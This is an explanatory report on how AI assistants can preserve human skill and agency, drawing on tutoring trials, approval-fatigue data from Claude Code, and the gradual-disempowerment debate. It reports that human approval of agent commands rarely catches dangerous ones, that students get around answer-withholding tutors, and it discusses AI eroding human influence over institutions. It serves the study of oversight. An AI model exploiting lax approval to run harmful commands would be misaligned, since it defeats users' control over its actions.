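Forcing functions also helped some people more than others. When the AI was wrong, the share of people who found both the right ingredient and the best replacement rose from 2 to 11 percent among those who enjoy demanding thinking. Among the rest, it rose from 3 to 6 percent, which could be chance, though both groups got clearly better at picking out the ingredient. The people most inclined to accept advice without thinking may therefore benefit least.

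*An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea with 214 people doing writing tasks in which generative AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, some had to identify assumptions behind the plan, some had to consider what would happen if a key step changed, and some did both. Asking about assumptions reduced overreliance most and did not increase mental load. Participants nevertheless considered the "what if" questions more helpful, so a developer who relied on their ratings would have chosen the less effective version. Combining the two kinds of question may have been counterproductive.

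Forcing functions don't work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which three of them failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations among 373 people assessing the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task. Forcing functions may well have the same limit, since a pause doesn't help someone who can't practically check the advice. None of these experiments shows how many people would keep a forcing function on, because participants couldn't turn it off.

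### Pausing for approval

If a tenant's agent drafts a message to the landlord and asks for approval before sending it, the request protects the tenant only if they read the message. They may not read it if the agent has already asked 29 times that evening for permission to open files.

The best data on this come from Claude Code, which until August 2026 asked users by default to approve each action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users approved 93 percent of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts the approval rate at 97 percent.

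A high approval rate is consistent with careful review. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, a perfectly careful user will approve 97. How often people refuse harmful requests is more informative, and Anthropic tested this in a coding study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each session, one permission request displayed a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6 percent of testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

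The drop is consistent with habituation, but most testers missed the command even early on, so they may not have been reading the requests from the start or may not have recognized the danger. They were also working in a test environment, where they had nothing of their own to lose. Developers protecting their own work would probably do better, but they would have to do much better for approval to be a reliable safeguard. Anthropic published the figures to support replacing human approval with an automated check, which blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

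Many users have stopped approving every step. Anthropic reports that 62 percent of users have used a mode that bypasses permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the text instructions that control a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the bypass mode.

### Habituation or a different kind of oversight

Anthropic's earlier data suggest a more favorable interpretation. People with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20 percent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in around 9 percent of turns (the stretches of work between a user's messages), compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when needed.

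There is some evidence that users make use of the decisions left to them. Claude Code users reject only 3 percent of permission requests but 39 percent of the plans Claude submits for approval. They clearly use their judgment when there is a real choice about how to proceed, although many rejections may be about taste rather than safety. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer named Kai who uses automated approval for all his own code but goes back to reviewing each step when Claude's work affects other teams. This is selective oversight, but the example is one person in a customer story.

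The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence than it seems. Users made only 32 percent of interruptions to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 17 percent because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they take on harder tasks, and that the default settings push new users toward manual approval. Users who reached 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day, since the data cover only people who signed up after mid-September 2025. Such heavy users may have been more willing to delegate from the start.

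Interruptions also replace some of the refusals that users would otherwise have made. Suppose a turn involves five permission requests and a user has a 3 percent chance of rejecting each one. The user would refuse something in about 14 percent of turns. If they switched to automatic approval and interrupted 9 percent of turns, they would step in less often than before, even though their interruption rate had gone up.

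Habituation better explains how people treat individual requests, but many users still make the larger decisions, as shown by the plans they reject. This combination could work well if the plan includes everything that matters. It works less well when the plan omits a harmful command, because the user has to interrupt before the command runs. Kai often runs three or four sessions at once and checks in when he needs to, so he has little chance of catching a bad command in time. Anthropic could test its interpretation by reporting how often users with automatic approval stop a harmful action before it happens and how often they notice it only afterward.

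## Defaults, prompts and rules that raise use

Claude Code's approval requests appeared on every tester's screen, but most testers still let a dangerous command through. Showing people a behavior is therefore not enough to get them to use it well. Developers, schools and parents can encourage use in several ways, some of which leave people much more choice than others. The table applies five of these ways to a student working on the algebra problem about the garden.

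| Lever | What the student sees | How the student can avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Visible option | A "Study" button next to the message box | Do nothing |
| Suggestion at the right moment | An offer of a hint after a wrong equation | Decline or ignore it |
| Default that can be changed | A chat that starts in study mode | Turn the mode off |
| Schedule set in advance | Study mode from 7 to 9 p.m. on school nights | Change the schedule, or wait until 9 |
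| Rule that cannot be skipped | No new topic until three answers in a row are correct | Stop using the product |

The schedule is hard to rank because its effect on agency depends on who chooses the hours. Students who choose their own lose only some freedom to change their minds, while students whose parents choose the hours may have had no say.

### Khanmigo opens by itself

For most of the Tennessee trial, students had to click an icon or a suggested prompt to open Khanmigo. On January 29, 2026, Khan Academy made the chat window open by default shortly after the page loaded. *One Click Away* reports no detectable change in the share of exercise sessions with a student message, the share of sessions with both a mistake and a message, or the number of messages in sessions where students wrote anything.

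The study compared the same program before and after the switch, with no group that kept the old icon. The switch also happened between the winter and spring terms, so a seasonal drop in interest could have hidden a small increase, though probably not a large one.

Defaults tend to have large effects when they complete an action for people, as automatic enrollment in a pension plan does by taking money out of each paycheck. The open window saved students a click, but they still had to decide they wanted help, write something and work through the reply. Making study mode the default in a general chatbot would be a bigger change, because the student has already typed a question and the default determines whether the reply is a hint or the answer.

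### The redesign and the six-point improvement

Khan Academy then redesigned the whole student experience, piloted it with some districts, and began releasing it to American teachers in late June 2026. Khanmigo now offers help while students work and prompts them to explain how they reached an answer, so they no longer have to notice that they need help and put a question into words. Khan writes that students "retain agency over whether they engage or not", so the redesign relies mainly on suggestions, though it makes them much harder to overlook.

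If students chat more this school year, it will be difficult to tell how much these suggestions contributed, because Khan Academy also added daily or weekly missions, weekly streaks and gems that students can spend on accessories for Khanmigo. Khan Academy's *New AI Tools Bring Interactive Diagrams and Targeted Practice* mentions "preliminary signs" of more engagement with diagrams that students can manipulate, but gives no figure.

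The published figures come from tests Khan Academy ran between October 2025 and April 2026, before the general release. Khan Academy describes the result as a "six-percentage-point improvement". It doesn't show the calculation, but two separate gains in next-item correctness, of 3.4 and 2.7 percent, add up to about six.

Next-item correctness is the percentage of questions that students answer correctly without Khanmigo's help after using it on another question in the same exercise and session. A student who chats with Khanmigo about one problem and then solves a similar one alone counts as a success. The measure excludes students who ask Khanmigo for help again and those who never opened the chat.

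The first gain came from giving Khanmigo a summary of the student's recent attempts. The second came from telling it which prerequisite skills the student had not mastered and having it offer a short review. Khan Academy randomly assigned conversations, rather than students, to the old or new version, so the same student could get both versions.

Khan Academy's own paper on the tests, *Methodologies for Improving the Quality of AI Tutoring in K-12 Education* (Udeshi, Khazenzon and colleagues, 2026), gives margins of error that make the total less certain. The first gain was 3.37 percent, plus or minus 3.79, so the data are compatible with no effect. The second was 2.74 percent, plus or minus 2.46. Adding them assumes that the two changes work as well together as they do separately. It also tends to overstate the benefit, because a company that runs many tests and keeps the most successful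 changes will keep some whose results were partly due to luck.

The units are unclear too. Udeshi and colleagues report percent increases, while the six-point claim is in percentage points. If students had been getting 60 percent of these questions right and the gains were relative to that, the two gains combined would equal a little under four percentage points.

The improvement, whatever its exact size, was measured in students minutes after they used the tutor. It doesn't cover the roughly 85 percent of students with access to Khanmigo who, according to Khan Academy, don't engage with it.

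Other tests in the series are more informative about use. When Khan Academy cut the time Khanmigo took to finish a reply by about a third, conversations became 4.65 percent longer (plus or minus 2.98). Faster replies are an attractive way to raise use because they take no choice away from anyone.

Stricter withholding of answers had mixed effects. After one change, Khanmigo gave away the final answer 85.5 percent less often. Conversations became almost 8 percent longer, which a developer who counted only messages would have recorded as a rise in use. But cognitive engagement, an AI model's rating of whether students were reasoning or just asking for the answer, fell by 18 percent. Udeshi and colleagues think students were asking for the answer more often because they were no longer getting it.

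### NUMI: help after mistakes and three in a row

Oreopoulos and colleagues tested stronger ways to raise use among more than 6,000 middle school students in the same Tennessee district. They built a math practice site called NUMI, which students used for one class period of about 50 minutes in March 2026. Each student watched a short video and worked through up to two exercises. About a week later, students took a test with two questions on the topic they had practiced and two on a topic they had not.

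The researchers randomly varied two features for each student. Half had an AI tutor that started a step-by-step walkthrough, unprompted, after a student's first mistake. After later mistakes, it alternated between walkthroughs and reviewing the solution. A "Help me get started" button also let these students choose between two possible first steps, one of them a common misconception. Students without the tutor saw a worked solution after each mistake.

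Separately, half of the students worked under a mastery rule, which required them to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. Copying a worked solution would not help them much, because they still had to solve the next question. The other students could move on without three correct answers in a row.

Among students without the AI tutor, the rule added 4.6 questions and 6.7 minutes to the first exercise and raised the share who reached three in a row by 28.7 percentage points. But on the test a week later, these students did no better than those who were free to move on. The 4.6 extra questions produced only 1.2 more correct answers, so much of the extra practice consisted of wrong answers. Oreopoulos and colleagues suggest that some students may have reached the streak through luck or repetition.

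The AI tutor had a different effect. The next table compares students with and without it, all of them under the mastery rule.

| Outcome | Effect of the AI tutor |
|---|---|
| Questions completed in the first exercise | 2.9 fewer |
| Chance that the attempt after a mistake was correct | 8.5 percentage points higher |
| Attempts needed to get back to a correct answer | About 1 fewer |
| Time needed to get back to a correct answer | 2.9 minutes longer |
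| Correct answers to the practiced first-exercise question a week later | 40.2% compared with 37.0% |

Students with the tutor got through less material but recovered from mistakes in fewer attempts. After a wrong answer to the second question, they were 9.4 percentage points more likely to get the third one right. Some of this advantage came from the "Help me get started" button, but 5.9 points remained after the researchers' most conservative correction for it. The recovery comparison is not fully randomized, because the tutor also affected who made mistakes.

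The result a week later is weak. The difference of about 3 percentage points comes from a single question per student, and its p-value of 0.065 is above the usual 0.05 threshold. Oreopoulos and colleagues focused on this question with good reason, since nearly everyone reached the first exercise and the tutor left students less time for the second. But the broader comparison, which combined both exercises and subtracted scores on the unpracticed topic, was too imprecise to show a benefit. Without the mastery rule, the tutor had almost no effect on the test.

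The 3-point gain, if real, is respectable for part of one class, since practicing the first exercise without the tutor or the rule raised scores on the same kind of question by only about 4 points. The site was also slow early in the week, which probably hurt the tutor's results more because it needed more exchanges with the student.

NUMI solved much of the problem of low use, at least for one lesson. Under the mastery rule, students with the tutor went through an average of 2.3 walkthroughs and clicked for 3.2 explanations of individual steps. About 42 percent typed at least one substantive message about math. But the tutor started by itself, which guaranteed some use, and a single lesson can't show whether students would keep reading the walkthroughs once the tool was no longer new. The trial also had no version in which the tutor waited for students to ask, so it can't show how much of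 the benefit came from stepping in unasked.

The fence experiment has the same gap, because no participant had a Socratic tutor that they could ignore. The tutor opened a chat after every answer, and Asher and colleagues report that 89 percent of participants who made a mistake corrected at least one with its help.

### Choosing the next problem

A tutor can also raise engagement by giving students problems worth their effort. *Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a five-month Python course at ten Taipei high schools. All the students had the same chatbot, which avoided giving answers unless a student had first made a substantial effort. A randomly chosen half worked through a fixed sequence of problems from easy to hard, while an algorithm chose the difficulty of each problem for the rest.

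The algorithm estimated each student's starting level, likely ceiling and speed of learning. It updated these estimates after each problem, using signals such as the number of serious attempts and the quality of the student's conversation with the chatbot. It then simulated many possible sequences of future problems, picked the one with the best predicted result, and gave the student a problem at the first difficulty level in that sequence.

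Students who received adaptive problems scored 0.15 SD higher than the comparison group on a written exam taken in person without digital devices. Beginners gained 0.215 SD, while students who already knew some Python gained almost nothing. The adaptive group completed nearly the same number of problems as the comparison group but spent longer on them. According to The Hechinger Report, the difference was about three minutes per problem, or roughly an hour per module compared with half an hour or less. An AI model also rated the adaptive group's conversations with the chatbot as more productive, with more requests for explanations and fewer for answers.

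Chung and colleagues attribute nearly all of the gain to this extra time and effort. That is plausible, but the adaptive group also got harder problems on average, which would take longer anyway. Their evidence that harder problems alone don't explain the gain comes from a pilot with 28 students.

Students in both groups had to solve each problem before starting the next, and the site disabled copying and pasting. They had also volunteered for a course whose certificate they could use in college applications. The analysis covers 770 of the 1,047 participants and excludes dropouts and students flagged for cheating, among others. A less motivated class might respond differently. Still, the adaptive group put in more effort under the same rules, which suggests that developers can raise engagement without taking away more choice.

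### ChatGPT for Teens

OpenAI combined several levers in ChatGPT for Teens, which it launched on August 18, 2026. The company automatically places users in this version if they give their age as 13 to 17 or if its software estimates that they are under 18. OpenAI describes two features meant to increase the use of Study Mode:

- **Homework reminders** appear when a teenager seems to be taking a shortcut on an assignment, and redirect them to Study Mode.
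- **Study Hours** are times when Study Mode is on by default. Either the teenager or a parent with a linked account can set them.

A student who pastes in the garden problem and asks for the dimensions might therefore get a reminder at 4 p.m. and a guiding question without a reminder at 7 p.m. The reminder appears when the student has a problem to solve, so they don't have to remember a menu item. But it depends on ChatGPT distinguishing a request for a shortcut from a legitimate question, and a student who has finished the problem and wants to check "5 by 8" may look much like one who hasn't started.

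OpenAI's launch announcement doesn't report how many teenagers accept the redirection, how many set Study Hours, or whether those who do learn more. Lauren Jonas, OpenAI's head of youth and families, said that randomized trials of Study Mode had shown gains but declined to give numbers, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s*. The trial OpenAI described in March assigned college students to Study Mode, so it can't show how a reminder affects younger teenagers who just want the answer.

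Study Hours could provide unusually good evidence about self-control, because teenagers who schedule Study Mode for themselves are asking for a limit on their later choices. OpenAI could report how many teenagers set their own hours, counting hours set by parents separately, and how many keep them for a month or delete them just after a session starts.

### The paternalism objection

Most of these defaults, prompts and rules steer people toward something they didn't ask for but someone else thinks is good for them. The objection that this is paternalistic is strongest for adults who want a finished product. A shopkeeper who asks for a sales report has usually decided, reasonably, not to learn programming. An assistant that replies with a guiding question uses the shopkeeper's time for a goal the shopkeeper doesn't have. It also has less information than the shopkeeper about the deadline,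 the other work waiting and whether the skill will be useful later.

The worry about restricting people for their own good is practical as well as a matter of principle. NUMI's mastery rule took up nearly seven more minutes of a class period and, by itself, had no detectable benefit a week later. Anyone who imposes such a rule should at least be able to show that it helps the people it restricts.

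Adults don't always resent guidance they can't skip. Participants in the fence experiment had to use the Socratic tutor, yet they felt 0.52 SD better prepared for the test than people who got explanations. But they had signed up for a paid session and knew they were there to learn, whereas the shopkeeper hasn't agreed to a lesson.

Consent in advance is the best reply to the objection. If students set their own Study Hours, no one else is overruling them at 7 p.m., because they chose the restriction themselves a few days earlier. This is persuasive for people like the chess players, who understood that the best-move button was hurting their progress and used it more anyway. It is less persuasive when circumstances change. A student who planned to practice algebra may turn out to need one date for a history essay, which the earlier decision didn't anticipate. Advance consent also covers only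 what a person agreed to, and signing up for a chatbot is not agreeing to have it withhold answers.

Another reply is that people can easily opt out. This is a fair defense of a default that takes one keystroke to change, if users know about the keystroke. But students who give in to temptation can opt out too, so such a default mainly helps people who have no strong preference or didn't know about the alternative. Unless an adult asks for more, an assistant should probably only offer to explain, and drop the subject if the user declines.

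Duties to minors justify more intervention. Schools already make children practice things they would rather skip, and a parent who sets Study Hours is using much the same authority as one who sets a bedtime. OpenAI's safety argument supports this less well. Jonas says that if teenagers are going to have these tools, "they need to be by default safe". That is a strong reason to shield them from content about self-harm, but a worked algebra solution doesn't endanger them in the same way. The reason to withhold the solution is educational, and parents and teachers are better placed than a software company to decide when that reason applies.

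The duty also weakens as teenagers approach adulthood, but automatic enrollment treats a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old alike. It could also redirect adults to Study Mode without their agreement if the software wrongly estimates their age as under 18, even though the company has no duty to teach them. The Next Web notes that OpenAI has not said how accurately the software estimated ages in testing.

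### Students who go elsewhere

Every method in the table works only within one product, and users can switch to another. An increase in study mode use can therefore overstate how much people have changed their behavior.

Suppose students ask a chatbot 1,000 homework questions a week, 50 of them in its study mode. The company then makes study mode the default. The next week, students ask 400 questions in study mode, ask 300 after turning it off, and take the other 300 to a rival chatbot that just gives answers. Study mode's share of questions within the product has risen from 5 to 57 percent, but its share of all 1,000 is 40 percent. If students also paste 150 of the 400 study-mode questions into the rival to get the answer, they rely on guided help for only 250 questions, or 25 percent of the total.

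These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the size of the leak for a real study mode, but there are signs that it could be substantial. Kristen Musall, a geometry teacher at an Indiana high school that adopted Khanmigo early, found that students were frustrated when it wouldn't give them the answer. As far as she can tell, more of her students use AI just to find answers than to learn new topics, according to Chalkbeat. Some of the programmers in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies also used AI when they were supposed to work without it.

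Students can also get around a restriction without leaving the tool. Udeshi and colleagues report that whenever Khan Academy made Khanmigo better at withholding answers, some students quickly found new ways to get them, and part of the improvement disappeared. Most of Khan Academy's tests last one or two weeks, so they may end before students have adapted.

Users are probably more likely to switch to another chatbot when a measure leaves them less choice. A rule they can't skip gives them a strong reason to switch, whereas they can simply dismiss a suggestion. Strict rules are therefore easiest to sustain where an adult controls the screen, as teachers did during the NUMI lesson. A company that imposed the same rule on adults at home might mostly lose customers.

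Habits learned with a guided tool can also carry over to other tools. Students in the Swiss robotics course who had used a Socratic tutor later asked an unrestricted chatbot for more explanations than their classmates did. If guidance changes habits this way, measuring use only inside the product understates the benefit.

Testing people without AI avoids much of this uncertainty, as long as the researchers count everyone who was offered the tool. A Taipei student who retyped homework problems into ChatGPT still had to take the written exam, and would have lowered the group's average if the homework had taught them nothing. Leaving out students flagged for cheating weakens this check, since they may be the ones who used other assistants. Adults at work rarely take exams, so a developer who wanted to know whether a default had changed their habits would need to survey a random sample of users,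 including those who had left, about which other assistants they used that week and for what.

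## Whether individual adoption can preserve human influence across society

Even if every assistant helped its users keep their skills and make their own important decisions, people could still lose influence over society once employers and governments stopped needing them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that this could happen without any AI seizing power.

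### The argument step by step

Their argument has six steps:

1. Markets, governments and other institutions broadly produce what people want, though not perfectly.
2. People keep them that way partly through deliberate acts, such as voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The institutions also depend on people's labor, judgment and cooperation.
3. As AI takes over that work, people lose both kinds of influence.
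4. Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one institution spread to others. A company that grows rich from automation can spend the money lobbying against limits on it.
6. If enough institutions drift in this way, people may no longer be able to command resources or affect outcomes, and at the extreme may struggle to meet basic needs.

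The argument depends mostly on its second step. In *Gradual Disempowerment Shell Games and Flinches*, Kulveit summarizes the argument as the claim that institutions serve people mostly because people are useful to them. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them educated and employed. It also needs police and soldiers, who can refuse orders. If AI companies paid most of the taxes and machines did most of the policing, the government would lose less by neglecting its citizens.

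A bank's AI and a tax office's AI could each do exactly what their institutions want while everyone outside those institutions has less and less say. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think it isn't enough to make each AI system follow its designers' intentions.

This is a forecast, and the evidence for it is indirect. The closest historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less accountable to their citizens. But Norway has large oil revenues and is still a strong democracy, so the source of a government's income doesn't determine how it behaves. Kulveit and colleagues report that workers have received around 60 percent of American GDP for over a century, so the main economic change they predict was not yet visible when they wrote.

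Agency-preserving behaviors could affect some parts of this chain much more than others.

| Part of the argument | What an assistant could change | Support so far |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions need people's work | Keep people's skills worth paying for | Experiments on skill, but not on employment |
| People check and contest what AI does | Keep them able to spot mistakes | Experiments on short tasks |
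| People take part in public life | Build a habit of deciding for themselves | Experiments on workplace meetings, without AI |
| Firms and states decide how much to automate | Very little | Mathematical models and argument |
| Problems spread between institutions | Very little | Historical examples and argument |

### What people could do with the skills they keep

An accountant who can still do a company's books by hand can notice when an AI gets them wrong and explain the mistake to a manager or a court. The accountant can also take the work back if the AI fails or its supplier triples the price. Being able to do so gives both the accountant and the company some bargaining power, since a firm whose staff have forgotten how to do the work has to accept the supplier's terms.

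There is some evidence for the first part of this. Tech Policy Press' *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* describes research in which people given direct answers tended to rely on the system more over time. When the system later gave them bad guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. The claims about bargaining and taking work back are plausible but remain arguments.

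Many jobs may also come to require more skill at checking AI's work. EconoTimes' *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026) reports that an MIT study of more than 20 companies found employees moving into supervisory roles. Sharma and colleagues expect people to compete with human-AI teams before they compete with AI alone, so for a while the judgment of the people on those teams could influence what the economy produces.

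*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) models part of this worry mathematically. The AI in the model can only give advice, but its influence grows as a person comes to rely on it. If real reliance grows in the same way, an assistant that asks for the user's own view before giving advice might slow that growth. The model can't show how fast reliance grows in practice.

### From the workplace to civic life

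The other hope is that people who get used to deciding things with an assistant will expect a say elsewhere. The best data on this carry-over come from studies of workplace meetings rather than AI. Wu and Paluck (2020), in *Participatory practices at work change attitudes and behavior toward societal authority*, ran randomized experiments with 1,752 Chinese factory workers and 172 administrative staff at an American university. For six weeks, some work groups had a weekly 20-minute meeting in which the supervisor stepped aside and the workers discussed problems and goals. The other groups kept their usual meetings.

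Four weeks after the meetings ended, the Chinese workers who took part were less deferential to authority in general than the others, scoring 3.87 compared with 4.23 on a six-point scale. They also reported more interest in taking part in politics (4.06 compared with 3.80). The American staff became less deferential too, but the effect was smaller and less certain. The two hours of meetings produced modest changes in what people reported about themselves.

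A survey of more than 14,000 workers in 27 European countries is consistent with this. According to the University of Illinois, people with more autonomy and more say at work were also more politically active. This is only a correlation, and politically active people may seek out jobs that give them more say.

These results are weak evidence about chatbots. A supervisor who steps aside gives up real authority in front of a team, and the team finds out that it can run the discussion. An assistant that asks a tenant "Which way are you leaning?" has no authority to give up, and the tenant is usually alone. The civic benefit of agency-preserving assistants is a guess until it is tested. Researchers could randomly give people an assistant that defers on decisions or one that recommends, then ask months later about their part in unions, school boards or elections.

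### Skilled but not hired

People who keep their skills can still lose their jobs to AI. Suppose a translator charges $40 a page and an AI produces a slightly worse translation for $1. The publisher will hire the translator only if the better translation is worth an extra $39 a page. An assistant that helps the translator improve may widen the difference in quality, but the translator still can't match the AI's price and earn a living.

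Expecting a task to be automated can also discourage firms from training people to do it and people from learning it, which Kulveit and colleagues call anticipatory disinvestment. A student who doubts that there will be any translators in ten years has little reason to put up with a study mode's hints. Low adoption could therefore result from disempowerment as well as cause it.

### Two firms and their reviewers

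Employers may drop human judgment even when they would rather keep it. In an invented example, two insurers, Ash and Birch, use AI to decide claims and employ people to review the decisions. Each firm makes $10 million a year. The reviewers cost each firm $4 million and save it $5 million by catching errors, so they are worth having.

But the reviewers are slow. If only one firm drops them, it can settle claims within minutes, and it takes customers worth $4 million from its rival. It then makes 10 + 4 − 5 + 4 = $13 million, while the rival makes $6 million. If both drop their reviewers, no customers move, and each makes 10 + 4 − 5 = $9 million.

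| Profit in $ millions | Birch keeps reviewers | Birch drops reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Ash keeps reviewers | Ash 10, Birch 10 | Ash 6, Birch 13 |
| Ash drops reviewers | Ash 13, Birch 6 | Ash 9, Birch 9 |

Ash earns $3 million more by dropping its reviewers, whatever Birch does, and the same is true for Birch. So both drop them, and each earns $9 million instead of the $10 million it would have earned if both had kept them.

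Better reviewers could get the firms out of this trap, but with these numbers, each firm would keep its reviewers only if they prevented more than $8 million in losses, up from $5 million. An assistant that keeps reviewers alert and skilled would help them prevent more losses, while a more accurate AI would reduce the losses they prevent by leaving fewer errors to catch. If reviewers prevented less than $4 million in losses, the firms would be better off without them even if they had no rival.

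Firms must also pay more to keep reviewers attentive as AI errors become rarer, according to work by Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon described in Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*. Someone who checks 100 claims a day finds five mistakes a day if the AI is wrong 5 percent of the time, but only one every two working weeks if it is wrong 0.1 percent of the time. A firm may then rationally accept the occasional failure. This finding is about incentives and does not show how many firms have dropped their reviewers.

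The remedy depends on why the firms drop their reviewers. Suppose the first insurer to drop them gets bad publicity that costs it $4 million, but neither firm is singled out if both drop them. Dropping reviewers alone then brings in $9 million, less than the $10 million from keeping them. Each firm will keep its reviewers as long as it trusts the other to do the same, so a credible public commitment could be enough. Without that publicity cost, a promise is weaker because each firm gains by breaking it. Two firms that compete year after year might still keep their reviewers for fear of retaliation, but this is harder with dozens of rivals or a new entrant that never had reviewers.

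The law can also change how much reviewers save each firm. The $5 million counts only the insurer's own losses, not those of customers whose claims it wrongly refuses. If courts made each firm pay for $4 million of those customers' losses, reviewers would save it $9 million and both firms would keep them.

### A model of layoffs

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, derive a similar trap from a different cause. A firm that replaces workers with AI gets all the savings, but the workers it lays off then spend less at every firm in the industry. With two equal firms, each bears only half of the lost sales from its own layoffs, so each automates too much.

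Suppose each automated task saves a firm s and reduces sales by ℓ, there are N firms, and further tasks become harder to automate at rate k. Each firm then automates a share (s − ℓ/N)/k of its tasks, or none or all of them if that value falls outside the range from 0 to 1. Their combined profit would be highest if each automated a share (s − ℓ)/k. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas use illustrative values in which s is 70 percent of a worker's wage and ℓ is 35 percent. With these values, two firms would automate 1.5 times as much as is jointly best, and a very large number of firms would automate twice as much.

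In the model, retraining workers narrows this gap but doesn't close it, which suggests that better learning tools alone won't solve the problem. A tax on each automated task would close it if the tax equaled the sales that rivals lose when a firm automates that task, which is 17.5 percent of the wage when there are two firms. These results are theoretical and depend heavily on what happens to people after a layoff. The illustrative values assume that laid-off workers recover only 30 percent of their lost income. If they quickly found equally good work, ℓ would be zero and there would be no trap.

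### Pressure on developers

AI developers are in a similar position to the insurers. If one company's assistant requires more effort, its users can switch to one that doesn't, though no developer seems to have published figures on how many users it lost this way. Some buyers want the more demanding assistant. A school or hospital that has to answer for mistakes may pay extra for an assistant that keeps its people competent.

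Users may also lose a form of control they have already adopted. *Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of ad blocking. Between 2006 and 2011, browser extensions could stop any request a web page made, and volunteers maintained public lists of what to block. By 2024, Google had changed the rules for extensions, and Chrome could no longer run those lists in full. An industry coalition, meanwhile, defined which advertising was acceptable. People who cared enough could switch browsers, but the case shows that millions of users can adopt a tool and still depend on the company that owns the platform.

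### Doubts about the argument

The economist Tyler Cowen is "very far from convinced". In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asks when humans were ever in control, and expects a decentralized future in which many AIs, often with human owners, keep one another in check. He points out that a lone individual has almost no bargaining power against a united society, but that societies rarely unite against anyone, and he sees no reason why AIs would.

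This is a good reply to the idea that AIs will work together against people, but Kulveit and colleagues don't assume that they will. Ash and Birch drop their reviewers because the two fail to cooperate with each other, so more competition could make the problem worse.

In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that even if wages disappeared, some people would still own companies and could have AI invest for them. He therefore expects power to concentrate in a small group unless the AI is misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its owners don't share. He guesses that a future in which AI is aligned but everybody still loses power is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

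The objection weakens the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered, but most people would find little comfort in it. Someone who lives on wages and owns few shares loses influence whether or not the objection holds, and an assistant that preserves their skills does not give them capital.

Davidson also questions whether handing over decisions is bad. People are often selfish and incompetent, and a well-aligned AI might plan a city's flood defenses better than the city council. Insisting on human judgment could then lead to deaths, which is a serious problem for any blanket rule in favor of human decisions. But the council still needs a way to check whether the AI's plan is better and to reverse it if it isn't, which is easier if somebody in the city understands flood defenses.

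Jedlička (2026) argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* that these scenarios portray the public as far too passive. People have organized against technologies that threatened their livelihoods, from the Luddites who broke textile machines in 1811 to the Hollywood writers who demanded rules on AI in 2023. Jedlička adds that the workers now at risk are often highly skilled and may be better at organizing. He also expects the European Union, China and the United States to follow different paths, which makes a uniform global loss of influence less likely.

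The historical cases don't show that resistance will succeed. The Luddites' direct impact was short-lived, and a strike works best while employers need the strikers. But if Jedlička is right about resistance, retained skills matter more than Kulveit and colleagues' argument suggests, because people with those skills could bargain before AI makes them easy to replace.

*Preconditions of Gradual Disempowerment*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests by contrast that Kulveit and colleagues may overestimate how well institutions serve people today. If so, people have less to lose, but any remedy that relies on those institutions also starts from a weaker position.

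### Acting on institutions

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, taxing AI revenue, and making democratic processes faster and more representative. They admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence. They also expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps. The more profit a rule costs firms, the harder they will try to get around it, and countries that adopt strict rules may fall behind those that don't.

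Taxes show how difficult this is. *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure* (2026), which uses a model based on 2023 accounts for the European Union, finds that government deficits worsen when labor's share of income falls, because governments tax labor more heavily than capital. Governments therefore have a financial reason to care about automation for now. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) urges them to tax AI use before they lose the incentive to look after citizens. But a government that relies on such a tax depends on AI companies much as a rentier state depends on oil. The revenue could support people who have lost their wages, but it could also give the government more power over them.

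*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) favors consumption taxes while automation is partial, but warns that they may fail once AI can do nearly all work. In *An Economic Perspective on the Potential Challenges of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the economist Roger Myerson worries that AI could concentrate global power and recommends strengthening the local foundations of political institutions. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes aligning AI and institutions together. These proposals all rest on arguments or models, not on data from a society that tried them.

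Assistants could still help make some of these remedies work. A law requiring a person to review every refused insurance claim would bind Ash and Birch equally, so neither could win customers by dropping its reviewers. But the firms could satisfy it by hiring people who approve whatever the AI decides. The law would protect people only if the reviewers knew enough about claims to disagree with the AI. An assistant that makes them judge each case before showing its own answer might help them keep that knowledge.
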